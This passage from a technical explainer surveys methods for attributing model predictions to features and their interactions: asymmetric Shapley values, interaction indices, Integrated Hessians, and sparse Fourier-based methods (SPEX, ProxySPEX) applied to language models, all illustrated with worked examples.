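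The weights have to come from somewhere other than the masked outputs, and one possible source is knowledge of how the dataset was built. For example, suppose a model computes the volume of a room, with a baseline of zero. If the dataset lists length, width and height, the Shapley value gives each a third. If it lists floor area and height, each gets half. Giving floor area a weight of 2, because it stands for two measurements, restores its share to two-thirds and height's to one-third. Without such a reason, the weights only express the user's opinion about which features matter, which is what the scores were supposed to measure.

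Allocation rules can also draw on causal knowledge. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lets the user make some orders of adding the features more likely than others, which produces the methods in the Weber set described earlier. A feature's share of a dividend is the probability that it is added last among the features in the dividend's set. The scores still add up, remain linear, and give nothing to features that never change the masked outputs. Only symmetry, the rule that interchangeable features get equal scores, is lost.

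Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry can be undesirable when one feature causes another. If the cause fully determines the effect, both carry the same information, but a user may want to credit only the cause. One of their proposals allows only orders in which known causes arrive before their effects.

For example, suppose x₁ is income and x₂ is age in the earlier model 4x₁. With correlated features and conditional averages, the dividends are 4 for income, 2 for age and −2 for the pair.

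| Order | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders equally likely (Shapley value) | 3 | 1 |
| Age first | 2 | 2 |
| Income first | 4 | 0 |

Age affects income but income doesn't affect age, so the causal order puts age first and gives it 2. This is the part of the prediction we can trace to age, including its influence through income. The reverse order gives age zero, because age adds nothing once we know the income. Both results are useful, but for different questions, and we can't determine which order is causal from the model's outputs.

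Frye and colleagues say that putting causes first favours root causes. This is true when causes and effects are redundant, because the effects then receive the negative dividends. When the interaction is positive, putting causes first favours the effects instead. In the running example, if x₁ causes x₂ and arrives first, x₂ receives the entire interaction effect and the scores are (4, 8), so x₁ gets less than its Shapley value of 7.

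Their main example is a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, and averaged the scores over the dataset. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equal to about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Its asymmetric value is larger because sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

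An auditor might want the opposite order for some features. For example, the auditor might accept that sex may affect a prediction through occupation, but not in any other way. Putting occupation first then credits sex only with what it adds beyond occupation. Frye and colleagues propose a test of this kind for unfair discrimination. The result depends on which routes the auditor considers acceptable, which is an ethical or legal judgment.

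The causal knowledge doesn't have to be complete. In the software package *shapr* (2025), users sort the features into groups and specify the order of the groups, without ordering the features within each group. The package also offers causal Shapley values, for which users must specify whether each group is confounded, meaning that an outside factor influences several of its features. Causal Shapley values change the masked outputs by estimating what would happen if someone set the features' values instead of observing them, so they change the dividends as well as how the dividends are divided.

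## Reporting interactions without dividing them among features

Allocation rules have to split interaction effects because they score only single features. Scoring sets of features as well avoids the split. In the running example, x₁ then gets 4, x₂ gets 2 and the pair gets 6, which are the dividends.

Reporting a separate score for every set of features is easy with two features, but 20 features have 1,048,575 non-empty sets. Most methods therefore limit the size of the sets they report. With 20 features, a limit of two gives 210 scores and a limit of three gives 1,350. These methods must still choose how to divide the dividends of larger sets among the sets they report.

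### Three ways to handle larger sets

Three well-known indices extend the Shapley value to sets. All three are weighted sums of dividends, so they fit the Weighted Möbius Score, and they equal the Shapley value when the limit is one.

The Shapley interaction index comes from game theory. To score a pair, one treats it as a single player, adds the players in a random order, and measures the pair's interaction given the features already present. A set of k features that includes the pair now consists of k − 1 players. The pair is the last of them to arrive with probability 1/(k − 1), so it gets that share of the set's dividend. For a set S of any size, the score is

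I(S) = Σ over T⊇S of H(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1)

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Agarwal and Sundararajan, 2020) keeps the two features separate and measures their interaction given the features that arrive before both of them. The pair gets the dividend of a larger set of k features only if its two features are the last of the set to arrive, which happens with probability 2/(k(k − 1)). Sets below the size limit get only their own dividends.

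In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) choose the scores by a weighted least-squares fit. For every set of present features, the scores of the reported sets inside it should add up to roughly the model's output when all other features are masked. The fit must be exact for the baseline and the full input, and the other weights are those that produce the Shapley value when reported sets are limited to one feature.

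With a limit of two, the shares of the dividend of a set with k ≥ 3 features are:

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/k | 1/(k − 1) | 1 + k/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2/(k(k − 1)) | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(k − 2)/(k(k + 1)) | 6/(k(k + 1)) | 1 |

In the study-room example, with dividends of 3 for the book and 2 for all three objects together, the scores are:

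| Index | Book | Desk | Lamp | Each of the three pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 8 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Faith-Shap | 2.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1 | 5 |

All three indices give every pair a positive score, although no pair has an interaction effect of its own. Faith-Shap also gives the desk a negative score, even though adding the desk never lowers the output. The negative scores improve the fit. With only the desk and the lamp present, the true output is 0, while the Faith-Shap scores add up to 0.33 and the Shapley–Taylor scores to 0.67. Over all the masked outputs, Faith-Shap has half the squared error of Shapley–Taylor.

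When only single features are scored, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four conditions (linearity, symmetry, a dummy condition and scores that add up to the total). Dhamdhere et al. and Tsai et al. both point out that these conditions no longer determine the scores when groups of features are scored too. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both satisfy all four, and each needs a further condition to make it the only solution.

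The indices can disagree about the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues give the example of 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of s people produces s units, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, but one person alone produces nothing. From their formulas, each pair scores +0.1 under Shapley–Taylor, 0 under the Shapley interaction index and about −0.09 under Faith-Shap. They prefer the negative score because each pair lowers output in any larger group. But two people working without the others produce 1.9 together and nothing separately, so their dividend is +1.9. Faith-Shap summarises the larger groups well, but it gives each person an individual score of 0.95, which is wrong for someone working alone, who produces nothing.

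If no interaction involves more features than the limit allows, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both give the dividends unchanged, but the Shapley interaction index does not. In the running example, it gives 7, 5 and 6, which add up to 18 because the single-feature scores already include the pair's effect.

### Applying Integrated Gradients more than once

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended Integrated Gradients to pairs with a method called Integrated Hessians. It applies Integrated Gradients to a model and then again to the resulting scores. In the running example with a baseline of zero, the score of x₁ is 4x₁ + 4x₁²x₂, which is itself a function of the input. Integrated Gradients divides its value of 8 into 6.67 for x₁ and 1.33 for x₂. Doing the same with the score of x₂ gives:

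| | Part for x₁ | Part for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x₁ | 6.67 | 1.33 | 8 |
| Score of x₂ | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 |

The pair's score is the sum of the two mixed entries, 2.67, so Integrated Hessians reports less than half of the interaction effect of 6 as an interaction. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formulas, a pair gets 2κᵢκⱼ/d² of a Taylor term with total degree d, and each feature's own score gets κᵢ²/d². They propose a correction that leaves independent effects and pairwise interactions undivided and applies the method only to terms with three or more features. In the running example, the correction gives independent effects of 4 and 2 and an interaction of 6.

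Butler, Feng and Djurić repeat the operation any number of times in their 2025 work on higher-order attribution. (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had already described an extension to larger sets in 2023.) At every order, the entries for one feature add up to its score at the order below, just as the rows of the table add up to 8 and 4. This keeps the orders consistent with each other, but the higher orders therefore also depend on how Integrated Gradients divides each term.

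At third order, the value of a product such as x₁x₂x₃ is split equally among 27 entries, of which only six involve all three features. The other 7/9 of the effect is assigned to single features and pairs, although the product is zero whenever a feature is missing. More repetitions would assign more of the effect to the full set, but would also produce many more entries.

Butler, Feng and Djurić tested the method on 500 noisy examples generated from the function

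3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

For a fitted Gaussian process, which is a smooth statistical model, the second- and third-order scores recovered the interactions in the formula. This confirms that the method can find which features interact when the model has learned the function well. It's weaker evidence about the sizes of the interactions, for the reason above.

(For ReLU networks, it matters how one computes the scores. Butler, Feng and Djurić give a formula with second derivatives and also apply Integrated Gradients twice directly. For the earlier unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the formula gives the pair a score of 0. Applying Integrated Gradients twice gives it 0.35. The pair's dividend is 1.)

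### Are there only a few large dividends?

Calculating every dividend for a 100-word input would mean running the model on 2¹⁰⁰ masked versions of the input. Using fewer versions requires an assumption about the dividends, usually that only a few are large.

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested this on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences and treating ten words in each as features. They applied the same 5% threshold as Li and Zhang. On average, 29 of the 1,024 dividends were large for OPT-1.3B, 51 for LLaMA-7B and 30 for Aquila-7B. The upper bounds from their theory were much higher, at 184 to 293.

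Their proof assumes that masking less raises the average output, which held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The remaining sentences had more large dividends, 43 to 80 on average, but this is still a small fraction of 1,024. The number of large dividends varied widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, nearly twice the mean.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also list cases where the dividends are not sparse. If the output depends on whether the number of present features is odd or even, every dividend can be large. An OR of ten features has 1,023 dividends of 1 or −1. Random noise in the outputs also produces spurious dividends, and the variance it adds to a set's dividend doubles with each feature added to the set.

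All of this evidence about language models comes from inputs with ten features, few enough to calculate every dividend. It makes sparsity a reasonable assumption for longer inputs but doesn't establish it.

### SPEX: searching for a few large terms

*SHAP-IQ* (2023) estimates interaction scores of any order by sampling masked inputs. In one film review, it found strong positive interactions between "not" and "bad" and among "'ll", "love" and "this". But it must keep a score for every set of features up to the chosen maximum size. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of such methods at about 20 features and presents a method that handles more than 1,000.

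SPEX looks for Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. The Fourier coefficient of a set is the average of all the masked outputs, with the sign reversed for every output where an odd number of the set's features are present. In the running example, the coefficients are 4.5 for the empty set, −3.5 for x₁, −2.5 for x₂ and 1.5 for the pair. They can be converted into other scores. For instance, multiplying the single-feature coefficients by −2 gives the Banzhaf values, 7 for x₁ and 5 for x₂.

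Since a Fourier coefficient is an average, small errors in the masked outputs don't build up in it as they do in the dividends of large sets.

The search works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on batches of masked inputs, with masks chosen so that each batch yields sums of many Fourier coefficients.
2. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. Repeat each batch with systematically altered masks. Each alteration either reverses the sign of a large coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which features are in its set.
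4. Identify the set from this pattern of signs, using an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use for noisy communication.
5. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which can expose others, and search again.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a small language model that classifies film reviews. They measured accuracy by R², the fraction of the variation in the outputs that an explanation reproduces, on 10,000 random masks per review:

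| Words in the review | Model calls per review | Average number of terms | R² for SPEX | R² for LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 128–255 | 31,000–35,000 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 512–1,013 | 39,000–43,000 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

SPEX also scored higher than LIME on question answering with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 0.55 against 0.46 for passages of 512 to 1,023 words.

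These results are impressive given how many sets there are, but SPEX saves no model calls on the shortest reviews, because 11 words have only 2,048 possible masks. At these settings, it starts to save calls at about 15 words. For the longest reviews, single-word scores already provide most of the accuracy. A random mask also removes about half of the words, so R² mostly measures how well an explanation predicts the model's response to heavily cut text. It is weak evidence of how well the explanation predicts the effect of removing a few words from the original.

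### Using decision trees

Interactions are easier to find in models built from decision trees. If a tree makes at most six splits on the way to any prediction, it can't have an interaction of more than six features. Dividends are linear, so the same limit applies to a sum of such trees. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) uses the structure of trees to compute the Shapley interaction index exactly for sets of any size, in one pass through each tree.

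*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) extends this advantage to other models. It runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains boosted trees to predict the outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. The coefficients are exact for the trees, but their accuracy for the language model depends on how well the trees predict its outputs.

Boosted trees suit this task because large Fourier coefficients tend to be nested. When a set had a large coefficient, on average more than 80% of its subsets with one feature fewer did too. Dividends need not be nested even when Fourier coefficients are. For example, a pure AND of five features has only one dividend but 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset.

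ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls and a fifth to a third of the total running time. The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, or roughly 9,000 to 37,000 for a 512-word review. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear fit. As expected, it did poorly on an artificial function made up of five-feature Fourier terms with no smaller terms beneath them.

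In the largest application, the "features" were the 50,000 training images of an image classifier, and each masked output came from retraining the classifier without some of them. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues reused 300,000 such outputs from an earlier project and found groups of near-duplicate images whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Few people have the compute to retrain a classifier that many times for a single explanation.

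### How much detail can a reader use?

Someone who sees all the dividends doesn't have to accept an arbitrary division of them, but there can be many to read. SPEX needed an average of 370 terms to explain reviews of 8 to 15 words, or more than 24 per word. ProxySPEX kept nearly all of its accuracy with about 200 coefficients, which is still a lot to read, though small compared with 2ⁿ. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single-feature scores.

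Showing only the largest terms can mislead, because dividends often correct each other. The three-sentence prompt from earlier had seven dividends that add up to 1.000. If we leave out just the one for all three sentences, 0.558, the rest add up to 0.442. A shortened list should therefore come with a measure of how well it reproduces the masked outputs. (Oh's labels, such as "redundant" and "gated", are a more drastic way to shorten the explanation.)

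Sometimes reporting a single interaction term is enough. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Separate scores for the three sentences wouldn't have shown that the model combined them.

Kang and colleagues also examined a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A small Llama model made the same mistake, but for that model SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the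 sentence about muscle strain. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 12% to 21%, even though the sentence is a reason not to pull the lever. This is only one example, but this kind of check is useful because the explanation led to a testable prediction.

Some tasks don't require a person to read the interaction terms. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues used an optimisation program to search the Fourier terms for the combination of words whose removal would change the output most. Removing those words changed the output more than removing the words with the largest scores in a linear fit. Dividing the interactions among the words first would have made this task harder, because the effect of removing two words together isn't generally the sum of their scores.
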